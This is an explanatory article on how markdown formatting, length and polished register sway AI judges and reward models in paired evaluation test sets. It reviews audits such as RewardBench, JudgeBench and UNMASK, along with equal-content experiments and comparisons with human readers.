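# How formatting and polished wording sway AI judges in paired test answers

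## What evaluator test pairs are and how style can give away the answer

An AI judge is a model that compares or scores other models' answers. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, choose training examples, and supply the reward signal for training new models. People can do this work too, but they are slow and cost money. These uses depend on the judge's verdicts being sound, and the usual way to check them is with test pairs. A test pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as better. The judge earns a point when it picks that answer.

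The two answers usually differ in style as well as substance. One may have headers, bullet points and bold text while the other is a plain paragraph, or one may read like a consultant's memo and the other like a text message. If the better answers in a test set also tend to look more polished, a judge can score well by favoring polish alone. If the worse answers look more polished, the same judge fails pairs it might otherwise have got right.

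### Two kinds of judge

A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to read a question and two answers and name the better one. It writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number, and the answer with the higher number wins. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), an early test set for reward models, describes the usual way to build such a model, which is to copy a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a number, and train the result on pairs that people have already ranked. The preferred answer in each pair is called "chosen" and the other "rejected", and test pairs use the same terms.

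The training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into chances of winning. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

An answer's predicted chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model until it rates the chosen answers in its data as likely winners, but the formula doesn't restrict how the model does this. If the chosen answers happen to contain more bullet points, scoring bullet points higher will reduce the training error, as will scoring correct facts higher.

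### Where the labels come from

Many of RewardBench's labels follow from how its pairs were built. One subset pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and others pair a correct program with a buggy version. The first method takes little work, but two models that far apart in ability are also likely to format and phrase their answers differently, so the label may coincide with a difference in style.

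*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor test set, used a different check for each kind of prompt. Small programs tested whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. For mathematics, a majority vote identified likely correct answers, and the team then verified every item by hand. For factual questions, two language models judged each answer separately, and an answer got a label only if they agreed. This means AI judges helped label a test meant to evaluate AI judges, though the team also spot-checked examples.

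Other test sets use human judgments. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each instruction, which gives ten possible pairs. Annotators chose A, B or a tie on five criteria and wrote a reason for each choice. They called a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of the comparisons but on overall quality in only 13.8%. So in well over half of the comparisons, they named an overall winner although neither answer seemed more truthful. Relevance no doubt decided some of those, but a label for "overall quality" can easily reflect presentation too.

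### How accuracy works

Lambert and colleagues count a win when the chosen answer gets the higher score, and accuracy is the percentage of wins. Random guessing would get 50%. Malik and colleagues mostly use sets of four answers, only one of them right, which lowers the chance level to 25%.

Raw accuracy flatters a judge, because guessing alone earns some of it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, therefore report Cohen's kappa beside it:

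κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Of the 21 prompted judges tested on RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90. On the kappa scale, guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

Position can also give away the answer in RewardBench, which lists the chosen answer first in every pair. This makes no difference to a reward model, which scores each answer separately, but a prompted judge that always replied "A" would get 100%. Norman and colleagues fixed this by randomising the order. Shuffling cannot remove style differences, because style is part of the answer.

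### One answer in four styles

Suppose someone asks how to keep bread from going stale. A plain answer might run:

> Keep bread at room temperature or in the freezer. It goes stale faster in the fridge, because starch recrystallises quickly in the cold.

Here is the same answer in markdown, the plain-text marks that chat programs turn into headers, bullet lists, bold text and tables:

```
### Storing bread

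- **Room temperature or freezer:** keep bread here
- **Fridge:** bread goes stale faster, because starch
  recrystallises quickly in the cold
```

A reader in a chat window sees a tidy layout. A judge that works on text gets the hash signs and asterisks themselves.

Register, the manner of the wording, can change with no markdown at all. A casual version:

> Just leave it on the counter or chuck it in the freezer. Not the fridge though, it goes stale way quicker in there because the starch recrystallises fast when it's cold.

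And a polished one:

> For optimal freshness, store bread either at room temperature or in the freezer. Refrigeration accelerates staling, since starch recrystallises rapidly at low temperatures.

Any two of these four answers form a content-equal pair, meaning they are intended to have the same content in different styles. A fair judge would call a tie, and a fair reward model would give both nearly the same score.

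A wrong answer to the same question might recommend the fridge because cold keeps bread soft. If the correct answer has the header and bullets and the wrong one is a plain paragraph, the pair is style-aligned, meaning that the better answer also has the richer presentation. If the formatting is swapped, the pair is style-opposed. A judge that knows nothing about bread but prefers bullets would pick the correct answer in the style-aligned pair and the wrong answer in the style-opposed pair.

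### The style-only judge

A style-only judge, which always picks the more richly presented answer and ignores what either one says, would get every style-aligned pair right and every style-opposed pair wrong. Its accuracy would therefore equal the share of style-aligned pairs in the set. Without any change in how it judges, it would score 70% on a set of 100 pairs if 70 were style-aligned, 50% if 50 were, and 30% if 30 were.

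Kappa does not solve this problem because it corrects only for the agreement expected from blind guessing, and the style-only judge chooses by style. With the answers in random order, chance agreement is one half, so this judge still gets a kappa of 0.4 on the first set.

Real judges presumably mix the two habits, which makes the total harder to interpret. We can compare the style-only judge with one that gets every style-aligned pair right but only half of the style-opposed pairs, and with another that gets 85% of both kinds right.

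| Judge | 70 aligned, 30 opposed | 50 and 50 | 30 aligned, 70 opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-only | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| All aligned, half of opposed | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| 85% of both kinds | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The last two judges have the same total score on the first set, so the total can't show which one relies on style. Balancing the set separates them, but it also makes the style-only judge seem to guess at random, when it is right on every pair of one kind and wrong on every pair of the other. Scoring the two kinds of pair separately avoids both problems.

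In *Style over Substance*, an audit of the EmoPrefer test set, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built something close to a style-only judge. In EmoPrefer, the judge gets a video and picks the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it. The team's predictor received only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. It scored 65.8 on a measure related to accuracy, where guessing gets about 50. Judges that the team trained on the task scored 66.5 with the text alone and 66.8 with video frames and sound as well.

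The predictor did so well because some of the writing models won far more often than others, with win rates from 32% to 79%. In 66% of the 1,625 pairs, the label favored the model with the higher win rate. The trained judges did not get the models' names, but the names were hardly necessary, because a simple classifier could tell from the wording which model had written a description 99.5% of the time. On the 552 pairs where the label favored the model with the lower win rate, the trained judges scored between 20 and 42, well below guessing.

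EmoPrefer differs somewhat from ordinary chat answers, and its giveaways were authorship and length, with no separate test of markdown. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of those 552 labels may be mistakes that would lower even a perfect judge's score. Still, the trained judges sided with the better record in 63% to 80% of those pairs, which is hard to explain by labelling mistakes alone.

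### Bias and error

When a judge picks the worse answer, it is tempting to blame the formatting. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give a formal account of when that is fair. A judge J receives an instruction I, a set of answers R, and a context C, which might include a remark that most people prefer the second answer. Let Q stand for how well each answer does the task. An ideal verdict depends on Q and nothing else:

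J(I, R, C) = f(Q)

In practice a verdict may also depend on the context and on Z, the features of an answer that are irrelevant to the task, such as formatting, tone and length:

J(I, R, C) = f(Q, Z, C)

Zhou and colleagues call a judge biased if its verdict shifts systematically when Z or C changes while Q stays fixed. They call it an error when the judge misreads Q because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning. One of their examples of error is a question about the square root of 36, where the rejected answer gives 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that prefers this answer has missed the bad arithmetic, and style may have played no part. They criticize earlier work for classifying such cases as bias.

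A single wrong verdict doesn't show whether style swayed the judge or the judge had the facts wrong. Suppose the judge picks the bulleted answer that recommends the fridge in the style-opposed bread pair. The bullets may have swayed it, or it may have picked up the common belief that fridges keep bread fresh from its training, in which case it would have chosen the same answer in plain prose. Right verdicts on style-aligned pairs are also ambiguous, because knowledge and a preference for bullets lead to the same choice.

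Research on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers, has faced this problem too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines the bias as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. Without that baseline, a judge that is merely bad at hard questions would appear to prefer its own answers.

The natural baseline for measuring the effect of style is the same answer before restyling. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives an example with GPT-4 as the judge. Two answers to a mathematics problem were both correct, but B was slightly more rigorous, and GPT-4 ranked it above A. With bold text added to A, GPT-4 ranked A above B. If only the bold changed, misread mathematics cannot explain the new ranking.

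One changed verdict could still be noise, because prompted judges are not always consistent. Norman and colleagues cite repeat tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at the most deterministic setting, but as little as 70% of the time at a more random one. So the comparison has to cover many pairs and show verdicts shifting in one direction. This is why Zhou and colleagues, in their benchmark JudgeBiasBench, judge each pair before and after a change of style.

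Q and Z are not always easy to separate. A table may well help someone who asks for a comparison of five phones, in which case it belongs to Q. The bullets in the bread answer barely help the reader, so it is fair to count them as Z. Many prompts fall between these cases, and whoever builds the test has to decide whether the formatting counts as Q or Z.

### The usual list of style features

To study Z, researchers need features they can count. The usual four come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024) examined how much style affected the site's rankings. It took the Bradley–Terry regression that already turned votes into model scores and added the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold elements and lists. Each difference was relative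 to the total for the two answers, so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When length was left out, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold. Length and markdown tend to occur together, so some of the effect the regression assigns to one may belong to the other. Adjusting for style also changed the rankings, with GPT-4o-mini dropping from 6th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 6th to 4th.

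These votes came from people, not AI judges, and the analysis was observational, as LMSYS warned, so longer answers may win because they are better. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the site's list, but length, headers, bold and lists remain the core. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena, and found that bold had the largest association with winning of any formatting feature. Each standard deviation of extra bold went with 19% higher odds of winning. Votes alone cannot show whether bold sways people or is just more common in better answers.

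## Audits of existing test sets: how well formatting predicts the label

A researcher can check whether formatting predicts the labels in a test set without running an AI judge. The check compares how often headers, bullet points and greater length appear in the chosen answers and in the rejected ones.

### Strong models against weak ones

RewardBench is a good example of how such differences get in. Of the 358 pairs in its Chat section, 290 set answers from one fixed model against answers from another. Lambert and colleagues picked the models by their win rates on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that compares models with a reference model:

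| Pairs | Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | GPT-4 Turbo (97.7% win rate) | Alpaca 7B (26.5%) |
| 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B (92.7%) | Guanaco 13B (52.6%) |
| 95 | Tülu 2 70B (95.0%) | Davinci003 (50.0%) |

The team checked these pairs by hand, so the labels are probably correct. But within each row, which model wrote an answer reveals its label, and so does any consistent difference in style between the two models.

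Lambert and colleagues controlled for length in the Llama and Guanaco pairs by choosing two models of very different quality whose answers were about equally long, averaging 1,790 and 1,774 characters. The answers within a pair can still differ greatly in length, and matching the averages does not control for formatting.

Reward models scored high on the Chat section. FsfairX, for example, scored 99.4% on it but only 65.1% on the Chat Hard section, and Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% and 57.2%. Chat Hard includes pairs in which both answers have a similar style, for instance because the same version of GPT-4 wrote them, but one answers a slightly different question. Those pairs also require closer reading, so style can't account for the whole drop.

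In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, humans wrote the chosen solutions and a language model wrote the rejected ones, which are faulty. A reward model called Beaver scored 8.7% on these pairs, compared with 54% to 67% on RewardBench's sets of code pairs, where the two programs often differ by only a token or two. A model that couldn't judge mathematics would score near 50%, so Beaver must have been reacting to something that reliably separates the human solutions from the machine ones, possibly length, layout or phrasing.

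### Both answers from one model

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this problem by taking both answers from the same model. They give three reasons not to pair different models: the weaker model's mistakes may be too obvious, judges may rely on each model's writing habits, and a judge may favour its own answers.

The team took hard questions with checkable answers from existing test sets in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The team discarded questions it always got right or always got wrong, then paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. This produced 350 pairs, on which many strong judges, including GPT-4o itself, did only slightly better than guessing.

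Formatting could also have affected the labels through the automatic checker for the general-knowledge questions. The checker searches for the answer in a set form, so it can mark a correct solution wrong because of a small formatting slip. A judge could then have earned points for noticing the slip. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, extract each solution and grade it regardless of format. They dropped the answers on which the two graders disagreed, and a manual inspection confirmed that format errors had caused the disagreements.

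Taking both answers from one model removes differences in style between models, but a single model's style can also vary, with headers in one attempt and plain prose in the next. A wrong solution might also run longer, backtrack, or end without a clear final line. If wrong attempts tend to look different from correct ones, style still predicts the label, and the only way to find out is to measure how well it does.

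*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) gives a more favourable account of JudgeBench's design, describing it as forcing judges to analyse the answers instead of relying on length or formatting. The paper also uses a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude models, so that results do not depend on one model's style. The second set helps with quirks peculiar to GPT-4o, but not with habits the models share, such as rambling when they are wrong. The same caution applies to RM-Bench, covered in a later section, which also takes both answers from one model.

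### A search for giveaways

Counting headers and bullets misses any features that predict the label but that nobody thought to count. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search for such features in *UNMASK*. They built their method for text classifiers, then applied its first stages to RewardBench 2.

A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It must write each pattern, such as "contains more than three bullet points", as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks that the code matches the description and sends faulty code back for rewriting. The program then removes near-duplicate tests and runs the rest on every example.

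Next come the labels. Suppose that 40 of 100 rejected answers contain a header, against 20 of 100 chosen answers. The odds of a header are 40 to 60 among the rejected answers and 20 to 80 among the chosen ones, so the odds ratio is

(40 / 60) / (20 / 80) = 2.67

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that headers are equally common on both sides. UNMASK requires at least 1.5.

The ratio doesn't reflect sample size, because headers in 4 of 10 rejected answers and 2 of 10 chosen ones also give 2.67. Fisher's exact test accounts for sample size by calculating how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the same number of headers were distributed among the answers at random. That probability is about 0.003 for the sample of 200 and about 0.63 for the sample of 20, so the small sample provides little evidence that headers predict the label.

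Testing many patterns creates a further problem. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about five in every hundred useless patterns would pass by luck. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the m results from the smallest probability to the largest and finds the last rank i at which

pᵢ ≤ (i / m) × 0.05

Every pattern up to that rank passes. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of flukes among the passing patterns to 5% or less. Patterns that pass must then be significant again and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in the 30% of the data held back at the start.

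### What the search found in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search separately on each of the six subsets. The table lists some of the patterns they report. Precision is the share of answers with a given pattern that have the label in the third column.

| Subset (significant patterns) | Pattern | Points to | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (163) | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 0.82 |
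| Focus | More than 3 bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 0.81 |
| Focus | At least 3 bold sections | Rejected | 3.50 | 0.81 |
| Ties (195) | Answer much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| Factuality (3) | Markdown headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| Math (4) | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| Safety (61) | Refusal phrase, prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 1.00 |
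| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| Precise IF (0 of 95 candidates) | None | – | – | – |

Formatting predicts the label most clearly in the Focus subset, which tests whether an answer keeps to the question. Nine of its ten leading patterns concern length, layout or character counts, and the tenth is the phrase "In summary,". All ten predict the rejected answer. Bold text and lists are therefore signs of a worse answer in Focus, whereas *From Lists to Emojis* found that judges favour them. Ravuru and Srivastava nonetheless present the Focus result as confirmation of that bias. Because Focus leans towards style-opposed pairs, a judge with the usual bias towards long, bulleted answers should lose points on it.

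In Ties, whose questions have several acceptable answers, longer answers are also more often wrong. Earlier research, however, found that reward models tend to score longer answers higher.

In Factuality, headers are a sign of the better answer. About 47% of answers with headers were chosen (a precision of 0.47), compared with about one in four of all answers. The odds ratio implies that about 24% of answers without headers were chosen. In Focus, about 82% of answers over 300 words were rejected, but so were about 75% of all answers, so exceeding 300 words is less informative than its precision suggests. Shorter length is more informative, since only about 42% of the shorter answers were rejected.

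So a judge that likes markdown could gain points on Factuality and lose them on Focus. Averaging the two scores would hide both effects.

The odds ratio of 161 in Safety needs careful interpretation. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to apologetic refusals in their main text, but their full list assigns it to a narrower pattern, a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information. Apologetic words in general have an odds ratio of 25.5. More importantly, refusing is often correct in a safety test, and it's hard to refuse without using refusal phrases. A judge could rely on the word "sorry" without understanding the request, but the word is much more closely tied to the substance of the answer than a bullet point is.

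The stock opening phrase in Math looks more like one model's habit. If the model that uses it most often also gets more problems right, the phrase predicts the label by identifying which model wrote the answer. That would be a smaller version of the old RewardBench problem.

Some patterns reflect only the topic. In Ties, the names of Harry Potter's school houses predict the chosen answer with an odds ratio of 3.60, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to topic-specific noise. Their split balanced the labels between the two parts of the data, but they don't describe keeping all the answers to a question in the same part. If answers to one question about school houses were in both parts, the pattern could pass the second test without holding for any other question.

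Ravuru and Srivastava's method found no stylistic feature that predicts the labels in Precise IF, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions. There may be no such feature, or, as they acknowledge, it may be one that a line of code cannot capture. The method can count words and asterisks, but it can't recognise a confident tone or a consultant's register unless particular words signal it.

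### Checks by the people who build the pairs

Some researchers check their own data for leaks before publishing it. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs to test whether judges can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair. It received a list of points the user cared about, which it had to cover in the chosen answer and avoid in the rejected one.

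To see whether this had left a stylistic trace, Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. One used only the frequency of each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "but", which carry little content. The other used total length, average sentence length, number of sentences, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. The researchers trained both classifiers on the answers for 80% of the users and tested them on the rest.

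| Classifier | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five measurements | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone does not reliably reveal the label. That is fair, but some stylistic signal remains in the pairs, since all six results are well above the 50% expected from guessing. They are also not far below the scores of real judges. In the Arts domain, the function-word classifier scored 65.0%, higher than 9 of the 17 ready-made judges the team tested and close to GPT-5.1's 65.5%. The classifiers had an advantage, however, because they had trained on pairs from the same test set. Nearly all the judges still beat them in the other two domains.

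Part of that signal may reflect content. In one example, the chosen answer advises the user on how to talk to a supervisor, while the rejected answer discusses technical matters. The first kind of answer probably contains more function words such as "you" and "your". The classifiers also had no counts of headers, bullets or bold text, so their results don't show how well markdown predicts the label.

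Ma and colleagues then had another model paraphrase every answer, changing the vocabulary and syntax but keeping the meaning. Six reward models judged the new pairs almost as accurately as the old ones. The largest change was a drop in accuracy from 65.8% to 63.7%, within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the reward models were not relying on particular phrasing, but weaker evidence about length or layout, which a paraphrase may barely change.

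A simpler check is a surface-balance table, which lists the average counts of features in the preferred and rejected answers. Puri and Prakash (2026) published one in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, which studies whether reward models that learn to prefer harmful advice in one field come to prefer it in others. Their table covers mostly training pairs, but the same kind of table would work for any test set.

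| Pairs | Tokens: chosen | Tokens: rejected | Hedge words: chosen | Hedge words: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, harmful answer chosen | 221.4 | 235.1 | 5.76 | 5.85 |
| Financial, harmful answer chosen | 201.8 | 222.7 | 4.40 | 4.53 |
| Control, politer answer chosen | 138.5 | 107.2 | 6.05 | 4.43 |

The harmful and sound answers are similar in length and amount of hedging because Puri and Prakash set both independently of the label. They also generated the two kinds of answer in separate passes so that the model would not write them as a contrasting pair.

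The control pairs were meant to train a harmless preference for politeness, with sound medical advice in both answers. They are much less balanced. The politer answer is 29% longer and has 37% more hedge words. It contains an exclamation mark in 41% of the pairs, while the other answer never contains one.

This imbalance makes one of the study's results harder to interpret. The original reward model never preferred the harmful answer in the 799 evaluation pairs, but the version trained on politeness preferred it in 9.5% of them. Harmful answers in the evaluation set contain more hedge words on average, and the control training made the model more responsive to hedging, raising the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedge words from 0.07 to 0.26. Puri and Prakash suggest this may account for the 9.5%. They also note that the politer answers tend to be vaguer and more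 reassuring, as the harmful ones are, so we can't tell from the table alone which difference mattered.

### A giveaway that nobody uses

A pattern can predict the label without affecting a judge's verdicts. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any judge on RewardBench 2, so their results there describe only the data. In their work on text classifiers, they also edited examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, then measured whether the classifier's predictions changed.

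Two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on the same data to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In that data, a word like "there" or "is" in the first sentence combined with "no" or "none" in the second predicted contradiction with an odds ratio of 5.39. Removing this pattern lowered BERT's estimated probability of a contradiction by an average of 6.8 percentage points but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa.

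The strongest pattern, with an odds ratio of 10.01, failed the test for both models, but only 27 edited examples were usable, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The results on film reviews are clearer. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" predicted the label well, but none of the 13 patterns tested significantly affected BERT's predictions when removed. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words express the opinion the model has to recognise.

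A judge's score on the Focus subset may also partly reflect its formatting preferences. The unmodified Llama-based reward model in Puri and Prakash's study scored 98.4% on Focus. On other preference pairs, its scores tended to rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.34. A general preference for long answers cannot explain the Focus result, because the longer answers there tend to be wrong. A bias against bullet lists might have helped, but testing this would require changing the lists while leaving the rest of each answer alone.

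## Experiments with equal content: markdown against plain prose

Pairs of answers with equal content can test whether a judge reacts to formatting, which an audit can't do. If a markdown version and a prose version have the same content, a consistent preference for one must come from the layout.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran this test on five prompted judges with 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, following instructions and creative writing. For every question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer in markdown and the same answer in plain prose. The judge read the question and both versions, replied A, B or tie, and gave a reason. In the revised study, each judge gave 100 verdicts because it saw every pair twice, once with the markdown first and once with the prose first. The results here come from a basic prompt, and a later section covers the prompts Soumik tried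 for reducing bias.

### A signed score

Soumik sums up each judge's verdicts in one number:

b = P(prefers markdown) − P(prefers prose)

The score b runs from −1, when prose always wins, to +1, when markdown always wins. If the judge never calls a tie, markdown wins a share of (1 + b) / 2, so a score of +0.76 means that markdown wins 88% of the pairs and prose 12%. If the judge calls a tie on 10% of the pairs, the same score means that markdown wins 83% and prose 7%.

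A judge can score 0 either by always calling a tie or by picking markdown half the time and prose the other half.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Facts | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
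| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time, whichever order the answers came in. On creative writing, the preference for markdown was much weaker, and GPT-4o leaned towards prose.

Each topic score comes from only 20 verdicts on ten questions. GPT-4o's −0.15 on coding means prose won three more verdicts than markdown, which could easily be luck. The overall scores also depend on the mix of topics, since each is the plain average of the five topic scores below it. Claude, for example, scored +1.00 on the mathematics questions and 0 on creative writing.

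### Markdown always came first

When Soumik first published the study in April 2026, the markdown version was answer A in every pair. All five judges scored between 0.76 and 0.92, and Soumik called style the dominant bias. But a judge that simply favors the first answer would also have scored high. If m is the judge's preference for markdown and s its pull towards the first answer, then roughly

markdown first: b₁ = m + s

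markdown second: b₂ = m − s

and the first version of the study measured only b₁. The revision in June added a mirrored copy of each pair with the prose first. Averaging the two scores cancels s and leaves m, as long as the pull is equally strong in both orders. The range fell to 0.10–0.76.

Soumik had tested for order effects from the start, by giving the judges the same answer twice. No judge's lean towards either position exceeded 0.04. This doesn't show that order hardly matters, because a judge that reads the same text twice can see that it's a tie. When two texts differ and neither is better, the judge has to find some reason to choose, and order may then count for much more.

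If GPT-4o scored at least 0.76 with markdown first, and its true preference for markdown is 0.10, then s, the effect of answer order, is at least 0.66. With prose first, it would have scored −0.56 or lower, so it would mostly have been picking whichever answer came first.

However, order may not explain the whole drop. The study also uses 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human labels. On these, GPT-4o called 34 ties in the study's first version and 14 in the revision, with the same basic prompt. Soumik seems to have run the judge again, and the name "gpt-4o" can refer to different releases of the model over time. The old and new scores may therefore differ partly because the judge gave different verdicts, not only because the design changed.

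The length test had a similar problem. It compared short answers with expanded ones, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter. The first version reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. When Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length, three of the five preferred longer ones.

### Older judges and newer ones

Soumik dates the experiments to April–June 2025, although the mirrored pairs probably came later. Either way, the judge models are now well behind current ones.

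Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five newer prompted judges in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They changed one thing at a time in a judging prompt and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge got the same prompt again. Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the newer judges, but at least 21 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's apparent bias toward the first answer in Soumik's pairs is plausible. All five newer judges also marked down a better answer when the researchers padded it.

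None of the twelve tests compares markdown with plain prose. The order of the answers now has almost no effect, but an emotional tone sways the newer judges about as strongly as it did the older ones. A preference for markdown could have faded like the effect of order or persisted like the effect of tone.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, varied the format, but with older judges such as GPT-4o-mini and QwQ-32B. They had a language model write close variants of answers to 500 difficult chat queries, then measured how far each judge's scores moved. The shifts were generally fairly large and varied considerably between judges. Because their measure squares each shift before averaging, it shows the size of the effect but not whether the more formatted answers scored higher or lower.

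### Does formatting help the reader?

Headers and lists may make an answer easier to follow, which is the main objection to calling a preference for them a bias. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, this formatting would then be part of Q, the quality of the answer.

Soumik's topic scores fit this objection quite well. Steps and code blocks help with a calculation or a program, while a story rarely needs bullet points. The judges' preferences follow that pattern, but they would also do so if the judges had only learned what good answers usually look like. Technical answers on the web and in training data often have markdown and stories seldom do, so a judge could learn this association even if the layout helped no one.

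To test the objection, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs, and each chose the version they would rather read and use. Each saw the pairs in a random order, with the markdown displayed as headers, bullets and bold.

| Who chose | Markdown | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, 60 verdicts | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
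| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Soumik concludes that GPT-4o matches human taste and that the other four judges are biased. Llama chose markdown in 22 of 30 pairs (73%), but that figure understates its preference, because it chose prose only once and neither answer in most of the rest.

The human side of the comparison is weak. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Given how often each chose markdown, they would have agreed on about 50% by guessing, so Cohen's kappa is below 0.1. Soumik takes this as a sign that the choice is a toss-up for human readers, which may be right, but two people with different tastes would give the same result. One of the two also knew what the study was about. Soumik left out the answers of a third person, who chose the first response every time.

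Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 percentage points, which would allow a human rate of up to 70%. That is still lower than the rates for all four judges, though only just lower than Llama's. But the margin accounts for there being only 60 verdicts, not for their coming from only two people. It is also unclear whether the judges' percentages average both orders. The percentages are consistent with a single verdict per pair, and if those verdicts came from the original pairs, the judges saw markdown first every time, while the people saw it first only some of the time.

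Even a firm human rate of 57% wouldn't show whether a judge is wrong to choose markdown 100% of the time. If 57% of readers prefer the markdown version in every pair, a judge that tries to name the version most readers prefer should always choose markdown. But if nearly all readers prefer markdown in 57% of the pairs and prose in the rest, a judge that always chooses markdown would be wrong 43% of the time. Telling these cases apart takes many readers per pair.

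### A larger comparison with readers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to doing this. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it was more structured, typically as a list. GPT-4o then rewrote the result again to undo the structure. They compared the two rewrites with each other, leaving the original out, so that both sides carried any habits of the rewriting model. (The instruction printed for the second step is about removing flattery, presumably a copying error, so its real wording is unknown.)

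The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. Three crowd workers also judged each pair, and their majority choice was taken as the human verdict. The human majority chose the structured version as often as the four reward models did, but the reward models disagreed with it on about one pair in seven. When the rewrite added jargon or vagueness instead of structure, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs.

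This is a very different picture from Soumik's 57%. Part of the gap comes from the majority vote, which exaggerates a lean. If each reader independently chooses the structured version 80% of the time, the majority of three will choose it in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of pairs. Doing the same with 57% gives only 60%, though, so the vote can't account for all of it.

The questions and instructions may explain some of the rest. Short questions from a chat website include few requests for stories, and the crowd workers were told to pay attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which could make formatting seem more important than usual. In ordinary training data, where the answers also differ in substance, people preferred the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure.

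The low rate of disagreement is also weak evidence that readers and reward models agree about when structure is useful. Two judges who each chose structure at random 90% of the time would disagree on only about 18% of pairs. The result mainly shows that readers and reward models both tend to prefer structure.

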